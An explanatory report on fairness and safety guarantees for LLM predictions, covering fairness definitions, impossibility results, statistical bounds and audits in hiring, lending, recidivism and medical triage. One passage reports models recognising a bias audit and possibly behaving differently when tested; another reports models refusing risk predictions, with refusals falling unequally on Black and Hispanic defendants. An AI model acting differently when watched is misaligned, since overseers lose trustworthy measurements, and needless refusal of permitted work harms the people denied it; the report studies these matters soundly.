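# Can Large Language Models Give Guarantees of Fairness and Safety in Their Predictions?

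## What is a guarantee about a prediction?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it assigns sensible probabilities to what might come next in a passage. People now also use LLMs to predict things about a person that nobody yet knows, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will be arrested again, or whether a patient will die within three months. Statistical tools made such predictions long before LLMs existed, and researchers have spent years studying what would make those tools fair or safe. In this report, a guarantee is a proved statement that a named property of the predictions holds for a named population, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. Critics say that nobody designed LLMs to give such guarantees. Whether that matters depends on how a text generator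 produces a prediction and on which property one wants to guarantee.

### Getting a prediction out of a text generator

LLMs work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, describe the model as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. To write, the program picks a token from that list, adds it to the text and runs again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make this quantity small:

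$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the training text and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls when the model gives $x_t$ more probability. The formula has no term for the error rates of different groups or for the harm a sentence might do, and in this literal sense the critics are right about the design. Developers then train the model further on example instructions and on people's ratings of answers, which makes it more polite and more willing to refuse. But rating one answer does not compare error rates between groups, such as false alarms among men and among women. Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, add that training objectives usually aim at accuracy, and that a model can gain accuracy from a coincidence in the data, as when all the positive examples come from male authors.

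Minimising the loss does, however, pull the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that if this text represents the task, the probabilities will be well calibrated, so that things given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Web pages don't meet that condition for lending decisions, because they are not a sample of loan applicants with their repayment records. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that predicts calibration for models trained only with this loss, on questions like those in the training data. The theory makes no such prediction for models later trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), which include most chatbots. It also predicts that writing out reasoning before the answer will break the mechanism that produces calibration.

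There are three common ways to read a prediction from a model. One is to look at the probabilities of the answer tokens. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built a software package that turns US census records into prompts. A prompt lists facts about a survey respondent, asks whether the person earned more or less than 50,000 dollars, offers the options A and B, and stops just before the answer. The package then takes the model's probabilities for the two letters and rescales them so that they add up to one:

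$$r = \frac{P(\mathrm{A})}{P(\mathrm{A}) + P(\mathrm{B})}$$

Models tend to favour an option because of its position in the list, so the package repeats the question with the options swapped and averages the results.

It is simpler to ask the model to write a number. This can work surprisingly well. On the income task, Cruz and colleagues sorted the predictions of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, into bins by score and measured the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies. The gap was 0.24 with token probabilities and 0.05 with stated numbers. But a stated number is still generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different kind of model, objects that an LLM has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. The stated numbers do seem to follow the way people talk.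 According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidences mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are mostly multiples of five.

The remaining method is to run the model many times with some randomness and count how often each answer appears. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that this frequency estimates the probability of an answer over all the ways to write it. A token probability applies to only one of those ways. For models that reason at length before answering, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates the uncertainty before any reasoning is written, which repeated sampling estimates, from the uncertainty that remains after a particular chain of reasoning. A model can be nearly certain at the end of every run and still give different answers in different runs.

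These readings are not interchangeable, and one of them, token probability, depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only that text when measuring the answer's token probability. The mean score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probabilities or stated numbers were better calibrated.

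Something similar happens with predictions about real patients. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model the hospital discharge summaries of cancer patients and read the risk of death within 90 days from the probabilities of two answer words. The model gave 69% of the patients a risk above 0.5 with one wording of the prompt and 36% with another, while 16% died. The ranking of patients from low to high risk changed much less. The chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived was 0.83 with the first wording and 0.86 with the second. So the scores carried information about risk, but a score of 0.5 did not mean an even chance of dying. A guarantee therefore has to apply to a model together with a prompt, a way of reading the answer and, for a yes-or-no decision, a threshold, not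 to the model alone.

### What "fair" could mean

Fixing how an LLM's text is read as a label or score also makes the ordinary definitions of fairness usable. Chu and colleagues note that the standard group measures presuppose class labels, which free text does not have. Once each person has a label or a score, the LLM is a predictor like any other, and the older literature applies to it directly.

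Suppose a tool flags defendants who it predicts will be arrested again, and that it has judged 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group 1, flagged | Group 1, not flagged | Group 2, flagged | Group 2, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Not arrested again | 10 | 40 | 4 | 76 |

Write $G$ for the group, $Y = 1$ for a new arrest and $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a flag. **Demographic parity** requires equal shares of flagged people:

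$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=2)$$

The tool fails the criterion because it flags 50 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2. But a tool that never made a mistake would flag the same numbers and fail too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) criticizes the criterion for this and for a worse flaw. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers the criterion useful in hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

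Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people whose outcomes were the same. **Equalized odds** is the requirement

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=2) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For $y=1$, this requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. The TPR is 80% in both Group 1 (40 out of 50) and Group 2 (16 out of 20). For $y=0$, it requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. The FPR is 20% in Group 1 (10 out of 50) but 5% in Group 2 (4 out of 80), so the tool does not meet this requirement.

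**Equal opportunity** keeps only the line for $y=1$. The tool passes with the table's current coding. However, Hardt and colleagues use 1 for the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, and here that outcome is staying out of jail. With their coding, the criterion compares people who were not arrested again. The tool then fails, because 80% of these people in Group 1 were not flagged, compared with 95% in Group 2. A product description that says "satisfies equal opportunity" is therefore ambiguous unless the vendor states which outcome it coded as 1.

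**Calibration** concerns the score $R$ instead of the flag. In the form that Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, use, it has to hold within each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r,\, G=g) = r \quad \text{for all } r \text{ and } g$$

A score of 30% then means the same thing whoever receives it. This is a weak requirement on its own. A model that gives every member of a group the group's average rate is perfectly calibrated, as Petersen and colleagues point out, but its scores don't identify who in the group is at risk. For a yes-or-no flag, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be equal across groups. PPV is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. It is 80% in both groups of the table, so the tool meets this requirement.

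All of these criteria are statements about groups. **Individual fairness**, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, constrains every pair of people $x$ and $y$:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

$M(x)$ is the set of person $x$'s chances of each outcome, $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. A plain cut-off breaks this rule for near-identical people on either side of it, so Dwork and colleagues let their classifiers decide partly at random. Somebody also has to define $d$ by deciding how alike any two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues imagined a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing the measure, and they count defining it among the most challenging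 aspects of their scheme.

**Counterfactual fairness** compares a person with the same person in another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as

$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g}(U)=y \mid X=x,\, G=g) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}(U)=y \mid X=x,\, G=g)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other group $g'$. $X$ stands for the observed facts about the person and $U$ for unobserved background causes. The arrow means "set the group to this value and let everything that depends on it change as well". To compute it one infers $U$ from what is known about the person, changes the group, and works out what the other facts and the prediction would then have been.

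Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how the facts about a person affect one another, and Kusner and colleagues use an example to show why they think the effort is worthwhile. In it, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by the colour of the car overcharges members of that race, even without looking at race. Deleting the sensitive attribute is therefore not enough. Swapping "he" for "she" in a prompt is a quick test, but it is not the same as testing counterfactual fairness, because it doesn't change other facts that the attribute may influence, as race influences car colour in the example.

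### Why no predictor can satisfy them all

The tool in the table has equal PPV and equal TPR but unequal FPR. That is arithmetic, and better engineering of the tool would not remove it. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. True positives make up a share $p \times \mathrm{TPR}$ of the group and false positives a share $(1-p) \times \mathrm{FPR}$. The PPV fixes the ratio of false to true positives at $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$. Putting these together gives an equation that Chouldechova uses:

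$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times \mathrm{TPR}$$

When PPV and TPR are both 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the first factor is 1, so the FPR is 20%. In a group with a base rate of 20%, the first factor is 0.25, so the FPR is 5%. If the second group's FPR were raised to 20% with its TPR unchanged, the tool would flag 16 people correctly and 16 incorrectly out of every 100 in that group. Flagged people would then have an 80% chance of arrest in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

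A well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was about this. Journalists at ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the Florida county data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and TPR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

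Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted calibration within each group and also "balance": people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. Call these two averages $a$ and $b$. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, so $p\,a + (1-p)\,b = p$, which rearranges to

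$$b = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-a)$$

The same $a$ and $b$ must satisfy this in both groups. If the base rates differ, that is possible only with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge, a regression or an LLM.

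These theorems are narrower than people sometimes assume. Petersen and colleagues stress that the two criteria conflict when both are applied to the same object. A score can be calibrated in each group while the decisions based on it have equal error rates, for instance because each group has its own threshold. A flag then no longer means the same thing in each group, and many people would also object to the separate thresholds. A guarantee of "fairness" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which criterion is met and which are given up.

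### What a guarantee has to say

A hospital might want to make this claim about an LLM that scores patients at discharge: "With 95% confidence, the chance that a patient discharged from this hospital gets a risk score below 5% and then dies within 90 days is under 1%, provided that the test patients were independent draws from the patients we will see." The property is that a particular bad mistake is rare. The population is the hospital's discharged patients, the stated probability is the 95%, and the assumption comes after "provided". The claim "our model is 99% safe" contains a number but specifies no property, population or assumption.

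Evidence for such a claim varies in strength. The hospital may have tried the system on 300 patients and seen no such mistake, but this measured result covers only those 300. A statistical bound extends the result to untested patients, but it relies on an assumption about how the 300 were chosen and has a small chance of being wrong. A worst-case proof needs no sample, because it covers every input in a stated set. For example, if a program deletes the field "race" before the prompt reaches the model, the output cannot depend on what was in that field. This is a real proof of a fairly weak guarantee, because the rest of the record may give the same information away, as the red cars show. Sales material tends to confuse the strength of a proof with the value of the property it proves.

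The step from a measurement to a bound is easy to follow when failures are countable. Suppose the true failure rate is $q$ and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is then $(1-q)^n$. For 300 trials and a rate of 1% that is just under 5%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore have produced at least one failure in about 95 tests out of 100, and a tester who sees none can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Clopper–Pearson bounds, which statisticians have used since the 1930s, extend the reasoning to any number of failures $k$. The upper bound is the value of $q$ that solves

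$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The bound is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would turn up only one time in twenty. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and three failures raise it to 2.6%. (Software often reports a two-sided interval, whose upper end for no failures in 300 is 1.2%.) If $n$ trials produce no failures, the bound is about $3/n$, so showing that a mistake happens less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

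The bound no longer holds with 95% confidence if the tester tries several prompts and keeps the best. Suppose the hospital tries 20 prompts on the same 300 patients and keeps one that made no mistakes. With 20 tries, it is more likely that some prompt makes no mistakes by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance that the bound is wrong by 20, which raises the bound from 1% to 2%. Wording changed the scores Zhan and colleagues reported so much that trying many prompts must be common, and a bound computed afterwards on the same cases gives little assurance without such a correction.

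### Averages, and the cases to come

The hospital's claim contains two probabilities. The 95% describes the test. If many hospitals ran such tests, at most about one in twenty would announce a bound that was too low. The 1% is an average over patients. Neither number guarantees anything about an individual patient. All the mistakes may fall on one group, and the test might not show it. If 15 of the 300 trial patients belonged to a small minority, finding no mistakes among those 15 would bound the minority's failure rate only at 18%.

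A model can also be calibrated over a whole population but wrong for groups within it. In the records that Zhan and colleagues used, 16.1% of patients died within 90 days, but the rate was 27.4% for pancreatic cancer and 6.5% for breast cancer. A model that gave everyone a risk of 16.1% would be perfectly calibrated over all the records, yet its estimate would be 11 points too low for patients with pancreatic cancer and almost 10 points too high for those with breast cancer. Multicalibration is meant to prevent such errors by requiring approximate calibration within every group of a chosen collection, but it guarantees nothing about single individuals. Individual and counterfactual fairness do offer guarantees about each person, but they depend on a measure of similarity and a causal model, respectively, which data alone cannot confirm.

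Statistical bounds also assume that the tested cases resemble future ones. The Clopper–Pearson calculation needs independent trials with the same failure rate. Many other methods need only exchangeability, a weaker assumption under which shuffling the tested and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. Patients drawn at random from one fixed list are exchangeable but not independent, since drawing one changes who is left. Suppose 99 past cases and one new case each have an error score, with no ties. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new one does is exactly 1 in 100. This argument does not depend on how the model works inside, which makes it attractive for LLMs. Conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold to keep an expected loss below a chosen level, builds on it. The past cases with known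 outcomes are called the calibration set, and developers have to keep them out of training because errors on cases the model has already seen would be misleadingly small.

A distribution shift occurs when the cases met in use differ from those in the calibration set. The proof then no longer applies, even if the model has not changed. For example, the system that gives everyone 16.1% would lose its calibration as soon as it was moved to a clinic that treats only pancreatic cancer. Cruz and colleagues note that a risk score cannot usually be calibrated to different populations at once, so their prompts tell the model that the person comes from a survey of US residents in 2018. Such a sentence may move the scores in the right direction, but only labelled cases from the new population can show whether it has, and for a 90-day outcome those take at least 90 days to collect.

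## How fair and reliable are LLM predictions without added safeguards?

Researchers can check an LLM's predictions against what really happened, as with any other statistical tool, and Cruz and colleagues built their census prompts for this purpose. In 2024 they tested GPT-4o mini and 16 models with public weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Gemma families, on data from 160,000 survey respondents. The prompts were "zero-shot", meaning they contained no solved examples of the task. The LLMs were compared with two conventional models trained on data from 1.5 million other respondents. These were a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and usually does best on data in tables. Developers have since replaced all 17 LLMs, so the results are out of date, but they still show clearly how such predictions go wrong.

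### Good rankings, poor probabilities

The table shows some results on the income question. Scores are read from the probabilities of the answer letters. AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random person who earned more than 50,000 dollars has a higher score than a random person who earned less, so random guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error, defined in the previous section, is the gap between scores and frequencies.

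| | AUC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 74% |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | 82% |

Every LLM with at least 8 billion parameters ranked people better than the logistic regression did. However, the LLMs' probabilities were far off, with calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.63 across the 17 models. This also made them less accurate. Llama 3 70B ranked people much better than the logistic regression but gave fewer correct yes-or-no answers, because its miscalibrated probabilities made 0.5 the wrong cut-off.

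A "base" model has only learned to continue text, and an "instruction-tuned" model has been trained further to act as an assistant. When Cruz and colleagues took scores from the answer letters, the two versions erred in opposite directions. Base models gave nearly everyone a score around 0.5, which overstates the uncertainty, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Relative to its accuracy, the base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22. Both had the same AUC, so on this task tuning made the model more confident but no better at ranking people. Asking tuned models to state a number reduced their overconfidence in most cases but made their rankings slightly worse.

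Income might be unusually easy to predict. The same LLMs did worse than the logistic regression at predicting who had moved house. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and transport. In most of the tasks, the model had to predict a hidden column of a table from the other columns. The AUC ranged from worse than guessing to above 0.9.

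A hospital that has confirmed that an LLM predicts readmission well still knows very little about how well it will predict infections. About 81% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between tasks within the same dataset, and only 19% was between datasets. Some of this is because certain columns are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by the one XGBoost achieved, the share between datasets rose to 53%, so LLMs seem to know some subjects better than others. But patients are affected by the actual error rate, even when other methods would also have struggled.

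Calibration was poor here too, with a median error of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama, but the usual fault differed from the one in the census study. On many tasks, the scores were consistently too high or consistently too low, as if they reflected the relevant facts but not how common the outcome was. The risk scores for cancer patients in the previous section fit this pattern.

The spread of a model's scores can help identify tasks it will predict badly before any outcomes are collected. On tasks where GPT-4o mini's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, its average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 over all tasks. A model that gives everybody about the same score probably has little useful information about the outcome. There were clear exceptions, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the spread only to decide which tasks are worth testing properly. Asking the model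 how well it would do was nearly useless, except to some extent with GPT-4o.

Medical researchers also build generative models directly from health records, which produce plausible future timelines of a patient's diagnoses, drugs and lab values. *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns against reading such timelines as forecasts. If 60 of 100 simulated timelines include a readmission, the software reports a 60% risk, but this is only how often readmission occurs in the simulation. With 100 timelines, chance alone makes the figure uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Running 10,000 would cut that to about one point, but the figure would still describe the simulator rather than the patient. Stanford HAI therefore asks developers to report calibration, how often the model fails to finish a timeline, and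 whether it relies on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes.

### Unequal scores and a flawed yardstick

Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In the two worst models that Cruz and colleagues tested, the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, Black people scored on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. If an Asian person scored 0.60 with Mixtral, a Black person with the same probability would typically score 0.43, so a cut-off of 0.5 would classify only the Asian person as a high earner. The other models had smaller gaps, and some base models erred in favour of Black people. The direction of the bias therefore depended on the model, and finding it required labelled data.

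Those scores were not used to make decisions about anyone. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on a task with higher stakes, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo each received short descriptions of the age, sex, charge and criminal record of 1,000 defendants from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. Dressel and Farid had earlier asked lay people recruited online the same question, collecting 20 answers per defendant, so the LLMs could be compared with both human and statistical predictions.

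No LLM was more accurate than the majority vote of the lay people, and the best came close to COMPAS only when the prompt stated the defendant's race. Police rearrested 47.6% of the defendants. The lay people and COMPAS predicted reoffending at about that rate, but all three LLMs predicted it at a rate well above that. The LLMs overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants, then for white and then for Black defendants. Black defendants still got the most "yes" answers, almost 50% more than either of the other groups. The LLMs gave the same answer as the lay majority for 83% to 87% of defendants, but the same answer as COMPAS for only 60% to 67%. They seem to have learned how ordinary people judge criminal records, as one might expect of programs trained on ordinary people's writing.

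Small changes in the prompt had effects that are hard to explain. Stating the defendant's race usually raised accuracy, but for Hispanic defendants it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama and lowered that of Mistral. Adding a photo of a face reduced the number of "yes" answers and made them more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants. A blank placeholder or a photo of a random person had much the same effect. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an image changes the decisions. They may be right, but the prompts with photos also contained an extra sentence telling the model that it was a judge, because GPT-4o otherwise mostly refused to answer. That sentence could have caused some or all of the change.

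They also tried telling the models to ignore protected characteristics and treat discrimination as illegal, an instruction Tamkin and colleagues had found useful with a Claude model. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama 3.2 stopped predicting reoffending for most of the people it had flagged before, and became less accurate for almost every group. Mistral NeMo improved for white defendants and got worse for Black defendants. The instruction also led to more refusals, and high refusal rates were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants, which created a new inequality in who received a prediction.

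All these accuracy figures use arrest records, which are a flawed measure of reoffending. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, some arrested people are innocent, and police do not patrol every area equally. A fairness guarantee computed from arrest records therefore may not hold for reoffending. For example, suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 40 out of 100 released defendants commit a new crime, and police arrest 30 of them in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds when measured against arrests, but it would flag 75% of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 50% in the second.

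The same flaw complicates the claim of over-prediction. The prompt asked about crimes, and more people commit crimes than get arrested for them, so some of the extra "yes" answers may have been correct. But the lay people answered the same question, and their rate of "yes" answers was close to the arrest rate.

### What audits of newer models find

Most recent work doesn't use outcome labels. An auditor takes one application, changes the name or some other sign of the person's group, and checks whether the model's answer changes. This is quick and needs no follow-up, but it can't show whether either answer was right.

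In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real job adverts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than identical applicants with distinctively Black names. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they did not test this, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from the earlier period.

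An average gap can also hide many individual differences. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3 points, but the two applicants in a pair got different answers in 15% of the 24,024 pairs. Most of those differences ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. That is acceptable under a rule about group averages, but the 15% is the relevant figure for individual or counterfactual fairness.

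The most careful test of current models is *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), whose main comparison was fixed before any data were collected. Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names in job applications, credit applications and descriptions of emergency patients, then gave them to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two models with public weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in callbacks was 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

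This is reassuring only about disparities large enough for the test to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not rule it out for lending or triage. Their study also has only 12 basic profiles per field.

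A model may also behave differently when the test is obvious. Shown four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equal, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a test for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Being listed first then raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender on rank, although the difference between the two may be due to chance. The order effect is probably still a concern for employers who always list candidates alphabetically.

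Names are a weak signal, and stronger signals produce larger effects. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and changed the neighbourhood in each to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area. They kept the applicant's finances the same and the neighbourhood's average income within 10% of the original, but included the minority share of the population in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but only 34.0% of the same applications after the change. Qwen2.5 7B and a finance-specialised version of Llama also denied minority neighbourhoods more often. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the minority neighbourhood,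 which leaves the applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

These are small models from 2024 and earlier, and the result does not carry over to the systems that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. Still, banks can run such models cheaply on their own computers. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names most in the hiring audit, so a bank relying on that audit would have expected the opposite of what happened with mortgages. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on one task does little to predict accuracy on another, and the same appears to be true of bias.

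Even within hiring, which gender a model favors can depend on the task. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit called back women more often than men. But when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, all five gave the male versions more, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, which used words like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert.

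Medical audits have had mixed results. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports that the largest audit of emergency care, by Omar and colleagues, collected 1.7 million answers from nine LLMs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that this audit found medically unsupported differences by race, income, housing and LGBTQIA+ identity. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash all changed how urgently they would treat identical symptoms when the prompt stated the patient's economic status. A ZIP code alone had a robust effect only on Gemini Flash.

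Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases of patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was statistically significant after correction, and the pain ratings were practically equal. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the first of the two experiments could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model matters more to a patient in this situation than racial bias within any one model. The same white male patient got the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

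### Right once and right every time

An LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues, cited by Young and Matthews, reran unchanged prompts on clinical systems built from six models and found that the chosen action differed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeat pairs. Such noise is hardly better for patients than bias, but an audit for bias has to subtract it. In an earlier study of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. Noise alone could explain the lower figure, but the higher one is hard to explain that way.

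Current models have the same weakness on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on the stricter measure, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

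A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model's errors are independent or always fall on the same questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, we should expect it to get four answers in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. If its errors always fell on the same 3% of questions, it would be right every time on the other 97%, and a developer could try to learn which questions not to give it.

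The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they would be at reading a loan file. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one recent model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text prompt doesn't require. But their questions have definite answers, unlike predictions about people, for which even perfect consistency would be little evidence of accuracy. In the COMPAS experiment, Llama 3.2 showed no variation over three runs of the basic prompt, and it predicted too much crime every time.

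## Why do critics say language models are the wrong tool?

Some critics argue against using LLMs for prediction because of what LLMs are, rather than because of poor results from particular models, since the next model may do better. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. It reviews the technical definitions of fairness and concludes that making a general-purpose LLM satisfy even one nontrivial definition is intractable.

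That conclusion could mean that no LLM is fair in every possible use, or that nobody can show an LLM-based predictor to be fair in one particular use, such as scoring loan applications at one bank. The bank only needs the model to be fair at scoring its applications, even if the same model is unfair when it edits emails. Anthis and colleagues mainly address the first claim. They accept that an LLM can do a conventional prediction task, but they set such tasks aside because companies do not mainly advertise LLMs for them. People do use LLMs for these tasks, though, so it matters which of the arguments also apply to a single task.

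### Hiding the sensitive attribute

A simple way to stop a model from using gender is to leave gender out of its data. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and companies often rely on it. When married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

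Anthis and colleagues argue that unawareness is impossible for LLMs. A developer can delete a column from a table, but personal characteristics appear throughout ordinary text, and removing them damages it. In their example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. If "Portugal" is replaced with "a country", the reader can no longer work out that Alice probably went to Brazil. LLMs can also infer what a text leaves out. Anthis and colleagues cite Staab and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guess personal characteristics from Reddit profiles. Outsiders also can't check what a model was trained on, because developers publish little about their training data, even for models like Llama whose weights anyone can download.

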